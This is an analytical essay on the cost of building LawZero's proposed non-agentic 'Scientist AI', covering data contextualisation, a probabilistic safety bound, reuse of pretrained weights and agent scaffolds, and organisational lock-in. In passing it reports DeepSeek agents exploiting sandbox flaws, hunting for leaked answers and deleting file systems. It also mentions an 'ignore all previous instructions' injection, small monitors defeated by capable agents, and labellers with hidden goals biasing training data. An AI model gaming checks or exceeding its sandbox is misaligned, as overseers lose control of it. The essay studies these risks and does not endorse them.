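They call this change to the data "contextualisation". It sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual statement reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim, in an FAQ, that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but the record is true because the society did make the claim. LawZero's *The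 Case for Scientist AI* explains that the system would likewise treat an instruction to ignore all previous instructions as the fact that somebody wrote those words, and would have no training that inclined it to obey.

The model also has to consider whether each claim is true, as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Suppose that a compound is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that its manufacturer would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. After the manufacturer calls it safe, the probability that it is safe becomes

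$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

If an independent laboratory that would call an unsafe compound safe only 10 per cent of the time reported that the compound was safe, the probability that it is safe would rise to 0.9. An ordinary language model may well learn how reliable each source is, since this helps it predict text. Wiblin suggested that current models represent the truth internally, and Bengio agreed, but he objects that nobody can reliably ask for it because the model answers as a person in that context would. In a Scientist AI, wording a statement as fact is meant to provide a way to ask.

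That depends on generalisation. Verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while most questions people care about are about society, where almost all records are communication acts. Bengio expects any failure to generalise to show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. But in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the factual statements might drift, and he proposed tests for this.

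The training objective is to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the evidence. If $P_0$ is the starting set of beliefs and $D_n$ is a data set of $n$ records, the right answer to a question about $y$ in context $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

The objective scores a predictor by how far its answers are from $P_n$, and only a predictor that matches $P_n$ on every question gets a perfect score. No computer can calculate $P_n$ exactly for all of natural language, so training can only approach it.

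Training must also never reward, penalise or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then makes it come true by playing badly for Brazil. A predictor rewarded for accuracy after people have acted on its forecasts would have a similar incentive to make them come true. The rule even forbids a developer from testing several versions with customers and keeping the most accurate one.

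A model can learn from outcomes without breaking the rule. Turtel and colleagues scored their model's forecasts against events that had already happened, and nobody had acted on those forecasts, so the training couldn't reward influence. Their method seems to satisfy the rule, even though it was reinforcement learning. But publishing the forecasts first and then training the same model on their accuracy would have broken it.

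Decisions about safety come afterwards, in ordinary code. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that the recipe works, then a 30 per cent chance of harm if it releases that answer. It compares this with the chance of harm if it says nothing. If that were 2 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 21, and the system would decline to answer. Bengio and colleagues use the logarithm of this odds ratio and let people set the limit.

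### What a Scientist AI could take from existing AI

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI can use any neural network architecture, so current work on memory and continual learning applies to it directly. He said that only the training objective and data processing differ, and he didn't expect the training to cost significantly more or less than ordinary training.

This supports the objection's conclusion but drops its first premise. A Scientist AI trained from scratch shares methods, chips and raw data with agents but not a pretrained model, so it would save none of the computing that goes into pretraining. Its developer could still reuse what they had learned along the way, such as which architectures work and how to stop a large training run from failing. That knowledge is also worth a lot of money, but it doesn't appear in the same accounts.

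Wiblin suggested that building a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would double the computing cost, because a company would have to train two models. Bengio called this roughly right. Earlier in the interview, he had said that a guardrail needs less computing because it specialises in predicting harm, but that a Scientist AI able to do an agent's work would need as much as the leading models. The saving on guardrails is uncertain, because Bengio also objects that a more capable agent may defeat a small monitor. He said that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars, so the completion cost is high even though the reuse is extensive.

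Running the system would also take compute. In the toxin example, it needs at least three estimates for each answer: the answer itself, the risk of releasing it and the risk of saying nothing. Each estimate is a single number, so this might still take little compute compared with an agent that writes thousands of words. It would take more if the system also averaged over many possible explanations before answering, as Bengio and colleagues propose for harder questions.

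Bengio wants to use all the data that companies now train on, suitably relabelled. Programs and their outputs provide hard facts, and companies already collect these to teach models to reason. Wiblin worried that a system trained only on statements would be hopeless at practical tasks like using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, without having to act itself. This is a good argument for the objection, because some of the most expensive output of agent training would help to train a rival.

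Nobody has published a finished method for contextualising the data. Bengio and colleagues state what it must achieve but give no algorithm. Wiblin suggested using existing language models to label who said what, when and where, and to pick out well-established facts, and Bengio said that this was exactly the plan. A labeller one tenth the size of the new model could read and rewrite the whole data set with about 7 per cent of the computing needed for training. This estimate assumes the rule of thumb that reading or writing a token takes about a third as much computing as training a model of the same size on it.

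The labeller's honesty may be a bigger problem. If a model with an agent's habits did the labelling and recorded its developer's claims as facts, it would bias the posterior that training aims at. A predictor could then match that posterior perfectly and still reproduce the labeller's bias. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has engineered the data to steer the outcome, and they acknowledge that attacks on the labelling system remain possible. A labeller with goals of its own, which they don't discuss, would pose a similar danger.

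There is also no finished Scientist AI to evaluate. LawZero's research list includes theory and experiments on ordinary language models, but no trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI could in principle recover everything an ordinary model learns about predicting text, using the same architecture, data and computing, but they say they haven't tested whether current training methods achieve this. If they are right, people could also build agents on top of a Scientist AI, and they say their guarantees don't prevent that.

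### The safety bound

The case for paying these costs rests largely on a theorem. It addresses the worry that training might happen to produce a predictor that answers most questions well but underestimates certain harms, so that its own guardrail lets them through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They prove that, at every step of training,

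$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

We can sort the predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most 1 in 10,000.

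The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands is also at most that. The only hard part is showing that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky moments with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, then the fraction that makes all 10,000 is

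$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio used a similar calculation in his talk. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns in a game of Go, random play wins with a probability of $10^{-200}$. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the argument is that training that never rewards effects on the world could favour the few dangerous predictors only by accident.

The independence in the chatbot example is unrealistic because a single network makes all of the predictions. One false generalization, such as that people who joke are never at risk, could cause thousands of errors at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that nobody has established a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ for any specific kind of harm, and that neither quantity can be computed directly. Researchers could refute the claim by finding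 many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

The fraction that matters most also seems hard to measure. The relevant band contains only random networks that happen to be as accurate as a finished predictor. Nearly all randomly initialised networks are useless, so nobody could find one in this band by drawing at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

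### Starting from existing weights

The theorem measures $R_{\text{shell}}$ at initialisation, so the guarantee depends on where training starts. Bengio and colleagues say that their predictor does not start from a pretrained language model because the guarantee requires training on enough contextualised data for the factual statements to acquire their proper meaning. They don't work out how pretrained weights would affect the bound, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their definitions.

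If LawZero starts from one saved checkpoint, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the finished system. Only one predictor is possible at initialisation, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 1 if that predictor is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. A value of 1 makes the bound useless. Even if the value is 0, the theorem would stop applying at the first change to the predictor's answers, because it also requires that training never reach a predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start.

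Adding random noise to the checkpoint would solve the formal problem, since many predictors would then be possible at the start. But they would all be similar to the checkpoint and would tend to share its dispositions. If agent training had left a disposition to understate some kind of harm, that one disposition would produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, so the errors would no longer be independent. Suppose one in 50 of the predictors in some band had this disposition. With $C_{\text{bad}}$ still at 100, the bound would be 2, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1.

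An appendix to the paper calls this kind of effect initialisation distortion. It notes that a network whose answers all start near 50 per cent has a helpful bias, because it doesn't start out rating anything as safe. A developer could give a pretrained model a new output layer with the same property. But what the model learned in pretraining would still influence which errors tended to occur together, so the new layer would probably not restore the original argument.

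One could instead count pretraining as the first part of the training process. Initialisation is then random again, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is as small as it was originally. But the whole process, including pretraining, then has to meet the theorem's requirements. Ordinary pretraining imitates text that nobody has sorted into facts and claims, and agent training rewards results, so there is less reason to think $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small.

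Agent-trained weights seem a worse starting point for a non-agentic predictor than a base model's, because agent training selects for getting results and not only for predicting text. This fits Bengio's preference for starting from a base model. It also fits the warning in the paper that training the predictor by interaction, with feedback from what happens next, would reintroduce the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

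A fine-tuned predictor could be very capable, because it would keep what the pretrained model learned, and it might also be honest. None of this shows that it would be dangerous, but its developer couldn't cite the theorem as evidence. Because the guarantee doesn't carry over with the capabilities, a Scientist AI that has the guarantee takes much more work to complete than a system that merely resembles one.

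The paper contains a weaker result that has no condition on the starting weights. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. In principle, long enough fine-tuning could achieve this from any starting point. The result gives no estimate of how long that would take, and if it takes about as long as a full training run, reusing an existing model saves no computing.

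### Whether late training can replace early training

DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) offers some evidence on how well fine-tuning makes up for what was left out of pretraining. The company, which sells data curation, pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly general web text. It then fine-tuned them on a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. For some models, the pretraining text had included this collection, repeated many times and making up as much as 5 per cent of the total. The others were trained on it only in fine-tuning.

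Models with early exposure did better in all three subjects. "Token saving" in the table is how many times fewer pretraining tokens they needed to match the best result of models without early exposure. The last column compares them with a model three times the size that was trained on the subject only in fine-tuning.

| Subject | Reduction in test loss | Token saving | Share of the gap to the larger model closed |
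|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

With a saving of 1.75 times, about 114 billion tokens of pretraining achieved the same result as 200 billion. In proofs, the small model outperformed the larger one. The models with early exposure also forgot less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less to learn. Mixing general text back into the fine-tuning data did not give the same benefit.

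In a separate experiment on translating English into Japanese, early exposure to translated text helped more when pretraining contained less Japanese. The gain rose from about 2 to about 5 per cent as the share of Japanese fell from 10 to 0.1 per cent. This might matter for a Scientist AI, since ordinary pretraining data doesn't separate facts from claims in the way such a system requires. If the pattern held there, teaching the distinction late would work less well than teaching it from the start. By the same reasoning, agent data in mid-training could leave habits that later fine-tuning doesn't fully remove.

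That is a large extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 3 billion parameters, and the experiments compared learning a subject early with learning it late. DatologyAI didn't test whether early training affects goals, honesty or a tendency to act as an agent. The differences in loss were also small, so one could equally conclude that fine-tuning provides most of the benefit of early training.

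The token savings are also a poor guide to switching costs. They benefit a developer who is going to pay for pretraining anyway. A developer who can download a finished model pays for none of its 200 billion tokens, so training a new one on 114 billion tokens is an extra cost. DatologyAI argues that the developer can recover this cost later, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. That might apply to a guardrail that checks millions of actions a day, but probably not to a system with few users.

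LawZero's planned experiments could provide better evidence if they also included fine-tuning a small open-weight model. Bengio described training models of less than 10 billion parameters from scratch with the new objective and comparing them with ordinary open-weight models of the same size, trained on the same data. Separately, LawZero would fine-tune a much larger model. If the larger model turned out to be less honest than the small ones trained from scratch, nobody could tell whether its size or its starting weights were responsible. The added experiment would separate these two effects and show how much honesty a developer loses by reusing a pretrained model.

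## Tools, scaffolds and standards built for agents

A project that trains its own model from scratch can't reuse an agent's weights, but it can reuse much of the software that developers have built around agents. The objection's third premise requires this software to be either easy to build or reusable, and most of it is. The easiest part to build, the loop that lets a model act and see the results, is a problem for the objection because it can add a lot to performance and a non-agentic system can't use it.

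### Component by component

Nowaczyk illustrates an agent's architecture with a system that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent fetches detailed temperature records, proposes an explanation and runs a simulation. If the risk is high enough, it reduces the vehicle's power. Each tool has narrow permissions. Some can only read data, others can only run simulations, and those that affect a vehicle can make only small, reversible changes.

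If the fleet's operator wanted a non-agentic system that only estimates the probability that a battery will fail, an ordinary program could fetch the same records, run the same simulation and give the results to the model. A technician could then read the estimate and decide what to do. The operator would keep the data connections, the simulator and the logs, and drop the planner and the commands to vehicles. The table makes the same comparison for the main components of a scaffold, with judgements inferred from what each component does.

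| Component | Use in a non-agentic system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors that read data | Unchanged | Ordinary code can decide what to fetch |
| Connectors that change things | Not at all | The system sends no messages and edits no records |
| Retrieval from documents | Unchanged or adapted | Code must write the search if the agent used to |
| Memory | Adapted | Stored facts are useful if they have sources, but old plans are not |
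| Sandboxes | Adapted | They can run programs to find out which statements are true |
| Permissions | Adapted | Limits on reading still matter, but limits on acting don't |
| Logging | Unchanged | Each record is just shorter |
| Evaluation suites | Adapted | They score finished tasks, not probabilities |
| Action loop | Not at all | The system answers and stops |

Bounded services could keep more of this, including a short action loop.

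The evaluation suites may need less work than expected. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, producing 5,778 attempts with known results. The probability tool could judge whether each attempt succeeded, as it could with recorded attempts from training.

The sandboxes are expensive to build but fairly easy to reuse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a platform that runs millions of them at once, with more than 2,500 on a single machine. DeepSeek had to add protections because its agents exploited security flaws, looked for leaked answers and sometimes deleted the file system. A project that only wanted to run known programs and record their outputs would need fewer of these protections.

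The action loop takes very little work to build by comparison. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) describes mini-swe-agent, a working scaffold for coding agents that has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. So the software that a non-agentic project can't use is a small part of the investment.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many connectors now follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024. The owner of a data source or service writes a small program, called a server, that lists what the source or service offers and answers requests. Each AI application needs a client to send those requests. Connecting 10 applications to 20 data sources could take 200 connectors without a standard, but it takes 10 clients and 20 servers with MCP. An eleventh application needs only one more client to reach all 20 sources.

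An application that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't have to be an agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes MCP as a standard for applications built on language models. The application's code can make the requests without the model choosing them. For example, code in a hospital's probability tool could fetch a patient's latest blood tests whenever a doctor submits a question.

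On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) also names Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as supporters. Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly. But ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support the standard, so a company that adopts it isn't tied to Anthropic.

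The foundation's other two founding projects are more specific to agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed goose, a framework for running agents. A non-agentic system might read an AGENTS.md file as documentation, but it has little use for goose.

A bank that replaces one company's agent with another's can keep all of its MCP servers. If it replaces the agent with a non-agentic system, it can keep the servers that supply data, but the new system would not use those that make payments or change customers' records. The standard therefore makes it easier to leave agents, but it makes switching between agents easier still. It also makes agents more attractive, because each new server adds to what all agents can do. If half the value of a typical server came from its data and half from the actions it allows, the spillover from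 new servers in the earlier extension of Arthur's model would be 0.5, and the lead needed for lock-in would be only twice as long as with no sharing.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

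The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. Under it, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer designed for that model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories through compaction, which summarises earlier material instead of deleting it.

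| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of effort, but the Provider Adapter still leads when effort is the same, by 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. It was also cheaper at every level, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000, compared with roughly $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into notes that the harness kept.

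OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

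The Astra result shows that a model's measured ability can depend heavily on the software around it, even when the weights stay the same. It doesn't show that scaffolds usually matter this much, because the games reward memory more than most tasks do. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so part of the 36-point difference may come from removing something the model had learned to rely on. The result is also weak evidence about investment, since a developer can turn on these features with two settings.

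Other large effects on this test are harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with file tools and a command line, against an official 30.16 per cent. But this is the toolmaker's own result on 25 games, apparently the public ones, whereas the official score comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. A harness can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game environment the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

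On ordinary programming, the choice of scaffold seems to matter much less. In the runs that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analysed, the scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. If about half the attempts succeeded, 0.3 per cent means that a scaffold's success rate typically differed from the average by about 3 percentage points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, so a bad choice could still be expensive.

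These studies compare one agent scaffold with another, but comparing an agent with the same model in a chat interface is more useful for judging a non-agentic system. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) made this comparison for machine-learning competitions. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and could correct the program. In the agent version, the model could look through the files, run code and revise its work. Both versions had six hours. Access to files and a command line produced the largest improvement in the study.

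Brilliantov and colleagues tried several search methods and several ways of organising teams of agents, but none significantly beat one agent working in a single long session with a few simple tools. With the open model GLM 5.2, that simple agent won a medal in 62.5 per cent of competitions, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best of four specialised harnesses.

This partly supports the objection, because a newcomer doesn't have to match years of work on elaborate scaffolds. But the chat version, which closely resembles the agent without tools or a loop described earlier, performed much worse. A non-agentic system could use every reusable component and still lose to agents at work that depends on trying things and seeing the result. The disadvantage should be smaller on tasks that need only a single answer. For example, in its two older puzzle tests, ARC Prize gives models no agent harness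 or tools and asks only for the finished grid.

### Training a model with its scaffold

Developers increasingly train a model and its scaffold together, so some of the scaffold's value ends up in the model's weights. *How I think about Codex* (Willison, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the company trains its Codex coding models with the scaffold present. Willison had not seen anyone from OpenAI acknowledge this before. A member of the Codex team told Turing Post that they use the product's tools in training so that nothing is unfamiliar to the model when the product ships.

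Codex edits files in its own format, which locates a change by the lines around it, while many other scaffolds find an exact piece of text and replace it. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to use its editing tool exactly as written, because OpenAI trained the model on that format. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* warns developers moving from another harness not to ask for a plan at the start, since the model may then stop before finishing. Cursor, whose code editor runs models from many companies, adjusts its instructions and tools for each model.

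To measure the effect of changing the scaffold, Thangarajah and colleagues ran four open models, all trained for coding agents, in four scaffolds and counted how many of 500 real software problems each solved at the first attempt. The table shows the three models built from Qwen3-32B.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before agent training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
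| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

SWE-Lego was trained on episodes recorded in OpenHands and did badly in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read its command format. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that agent training causes the dependence on a scaffold, since the original models' scores vary less. The variation is smaller in percentage points, but the original Qwen3-32B lost 72 per cent of its OpenHands score when run in mini-swe-agent, while SERA lost 51 per cent. Across four scaffolds, the four trained models beat their starting models in 15 of 16 comparisons. Most of these models therefore keep a good part of what they learned when they move to another scaffold.

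Developers can also train models to depend less on a particular scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on 576 successful episodes recorded in Claude Code, and it improved in other scaffolds too. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning across OpenCode, Pi, its own harness and several versions of Claude Code. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, performance kept rising as this training continued. Such training makes a model easier to move between scaffolds, but all of these scaffolds are for agents.

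There is less evidence about removing the scaffold. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models trained as agents wrote better code than the original model when both worked inside an agent scaffold. Without the scaffold, the trained model the study examined most closely was no better than the original. If this is common, an agent without its scaffold may be no more useful than the model it came from, even though its owner paid for a lot of extra training.

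### Technical debt and cheap rewriting

Companies also build up technical debt, the extra work that software shortcuts create later. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of debt that their earlier review had found in AI systems and worked out what form each would take in agents. Their examples include corrupted memories, fragile coordination between agents, and errors that spread from one agent to the next. They derived the mapping from theory and earlier literature, although they call it an empirical contribution, and left measurement to later research. The mapping therefore suggests where switching costs might arise, but not how large they would be.

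Some of this debt is a reason to leave agents. Suppose an insurer has written a lot of improvised code to pass work between three agents. If it replaces them with a non-agentic system, it no longer has to maintain that code. But if the agents have filled the customer database with thousands of notes, some of them wrong, the insurer has to check the notes before the new system can rely on them.

A defender of the objection could reply that AI coding tools make it easy to rewrite whatever can't be reused. *Harness Engineering*, a summary of an account by OpenAI, describes a team that used Codex to produce about a million lines of code and merge about 1,500 sets of changes in five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven in that time, and each engineer averaged 3.5 sets of changes a day. If replacing an agent's software went as quickly, even a small company could do it within months.

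The team was writing new software, though, and a replacement also has to preserve whatever people rely on in the old system, some of which may be undocumented. There was no similar team working without Codex for comparison, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. The engineers also found that they had to provide a well-organised project, suitable tools and clear feedback, and that the lack of these held them back, rather than the model itself.

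Easier programming also removes only part of the work needed to complete a non-agentic system. In the earlier example, the system still needed 60 units of work. Suppose 15 are for software and 45 are for collecting labelled data, calibrating the system and testing it. If coding agents cut the software work by 80 per cent, the total falls from 60 to 48. The same tools would also make it easier to improve the agents that the new system has to compete with. Coding agents could reduce some of the other 45 units too, but they couldn't speed up checking a medical prediction about the next five years.

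## Organisational commitments to agents

A company that had organised its work around agents would have to reorganise it to stop using them, even if a non-agentic system could reuse every model, tool and connector built for agents. The objection omits this because its premises are only about models and what developers add to them.

### A department that wants its decisions back

A hypothetical online retailer gets 20,000 customer requests a week. About 5,000 are hard and take employees 18 minutes each. The other 15,000 are routine, such as refunds and late parcels, and used to take employees 9 minutes each. Each employee has 30 hours a week for requests, so the hard ones need 50 people and the routine ones needed 75. The retailer then bought an agent that handles all the routine requests by itself and cut its staff from 125 to 50.

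The company now considers a system that only recommends replies and refunds. It runs on the same model and reads the same order records as the agent, but a person checks each recommendation before anything happens. If each check takes 3 minutes, the routine requests need 25 people. Suppose an employee costs $1,000 a week, and the supplier charges $1 for each request the agent resolves or 10 cents for each recommendation. Mistakes, such as refunds to fraudsters, cost an average of $1 per request with the agent and 10 cents when a person checks.

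| Weekly cost of routine requests | Agent | Recommending system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $0 | $25,000 |
| Supplier's charges | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Mistakes | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $30,000 | $28,000 |

A retailer that still had its 125 employees would choose the recommending system, which is $2,000 a week cheaper, but the retailer that already uses the agent has to rebuild several things before switching.

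| | What the retailer did for the agent | What the recommending system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Cut 75 posts | 25 new employees |
| Authority | Let the agent send refunds | People with the power to approve or refuse them |
| Skills | Stopped teaching staff to handle routine requests | Training, and experienced people to give it |
| Opening hours | Promised an answer at any time of night | Night shifts, or a slower promise |
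| Contract | Agreed to pay per resolved request | A price per recommendation or per user |
| Targets | Counted requests closed without a person | Checks on how often staff catch bad advice |

Suppose that recruiting and training cost $6,000 per person, or $150,000 in total, and new procedures and tests cost another $50,000. At a saving of $2,000 a week, the retailer would need 100 weeks to recover the $200,000. If it wants its money back within a year, it will sensibly keep the agent, even though it would choose the other system if it were starting afresh. This is a small-scale case of design lock-in, which a shared foundation model does not prevent.

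Only the $200,000 is a cost of having used the agent first. Any retailer that used the recommending system would have to pay the $25,000 a week for staff, even one that had never bought an agent. If the agent's mistakes cost only $10,000 a week, the agent would be cheaper for every retailer, and its success wouldn't be lock-in.

The cost of lost skills may be the hardest to estimate. New employees used to learn on routine requests before moving on to hard ones. Now that the agent handles everything routine, the retailer has to find another way to train replacements for the 50 people who remain, whether or not it keeps the agent. The recommending system also depends on people who can tell when a suggestion is wrong. If they approve each suggestion after 30 seconds, the retailer needs only about 4 of them instead of 25. That would save $21,000 a week in wages, but the system would in effect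 be an agent again, and the mistakes would probably return.

The retailer doesn't have to switch everything at once. Suppose that 2,000 of the 15,000 routine requests, perhaps the large refunds, account for four fifths of the cost of mistakes. To have people handle only those, the retailer needs 4 new employees. After the changes in wages and the supplier's charges, it saves $8,600 a week and recovers its hiring costs and the full $50,000 for procedures in about nine weeks. Switching the other 13,000 requests would then cost more than it saved, so the retailer would leave them with the agent. A retailer starting afresh would divide the requests the same way. Organisational lock-in is therefore weaker when a company can take back its riskiest decisions separately, and stronger when the mistakes are spread evenly or when one agent's work is hard to divide.

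### Contracts and the supplier's income

Leaving a contract can cost more than the jobs do. If the retailer has promised to pay for at least 10,000 resolved requests a week and the contract has six months left, it owes $260,000 even if it uses fewer. It can avoid wasting that money by waiting until the contract ends, so the contract only delays the change, unless it renews automatically. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warns against long AI contracts and doubts that many of them say to what extent customers can take their data, models and agents when they leave.

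Pricing by completed task also affects what suppliers want to sell. In the example, the retailer would pay up to about 23 cents per recommendation, the price at which the two systems cost it the same. The supplier's income from this customer would therefore fall from $15,000 a week to at most $3,500. Most of what the retailer now pays for the agent would go to its own employees instead. The supplier would save some computing because it would no longer carry out the requests, but probably not nearly enough to make up for the lost income. A supplier that has planned its revenue around $1 per resolved request therefore has a reason to neglect the recommending system, even when it would serve the customer better.

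AI companies have made large commitments to agents. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, reports that OpenAI cut back its Sora video generator, its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney to concentrate computing power and staff on its Codex agent. Anthropic had taken an early lead among programmers and businesses with its coding agent, Claude Code, and had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue. Both companies were preparing to go public, which would bring in new investors who expect that revenue to grow.

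The same episode shows that an AI company can abandon a commitment quickly. OpenAI had organised itself around ChatGPT, but it made Codex its main product instead when it saw where customers were spending. If customers began to pay as much for non-agentic systems, it could presumably reorganise again. But OpenAI says ChatGPT's success had led it to overlook programming and business customers, so a successful product can delay such a change.

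### How easily companies change suppliers

Accounts of changing AI suppliers come mostly from interviews and don't measure how many companies have changed or what it cost them. IT Brew spoke to two analysts and to executives at two companies, who agree that replacing an agent is harder than replacing ordinary software. Ordinary software always gives the same result for the same input, so a customer can check that a replacement behaves like the original. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, even if they come from the same company. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, imagines a pricing agent that misinterprets its old instructions after a change of model, cuts a price and sells 10,000 items before anyone notices.

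The software company 6sense tries to limit this risk with tests. Its product chief, Kimberly Bloomston, said that the company checks each new agent in seven areas, and that the tests turn changing a model from "a leap of faith into a regression test", a routine check that nothing has stopped working. The hardest things to move, in the company's view, are fine-tuned models, search indexes, instructions written around one model's quirks, and its history of evaluations. It keeps the first three to a minimum for that reason.

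The pharmaceutical company Sanofi tried from the beginning to avoid depending on outside suppliers. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, turned down early AI contracts and had Concierge, an internal system, built on a central store of the company's own data. Even so, he told IT Brew that Sanofi is still working out how to disentangle itself from suppliers, which increasingly offer their own agents.

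Low starting prices can make the problem worse. Carlsson says that suppliers usually subsidise agents and run them on their own computers, so anyone in a company can afford to start one. The IT department then has to support them all, and some companies have thousands or even tens of thousands. Carlsson says that many departments don't yet have a settled way to list their kinds of agent or what each consists of, which makes it hard to know what moving them would involve.

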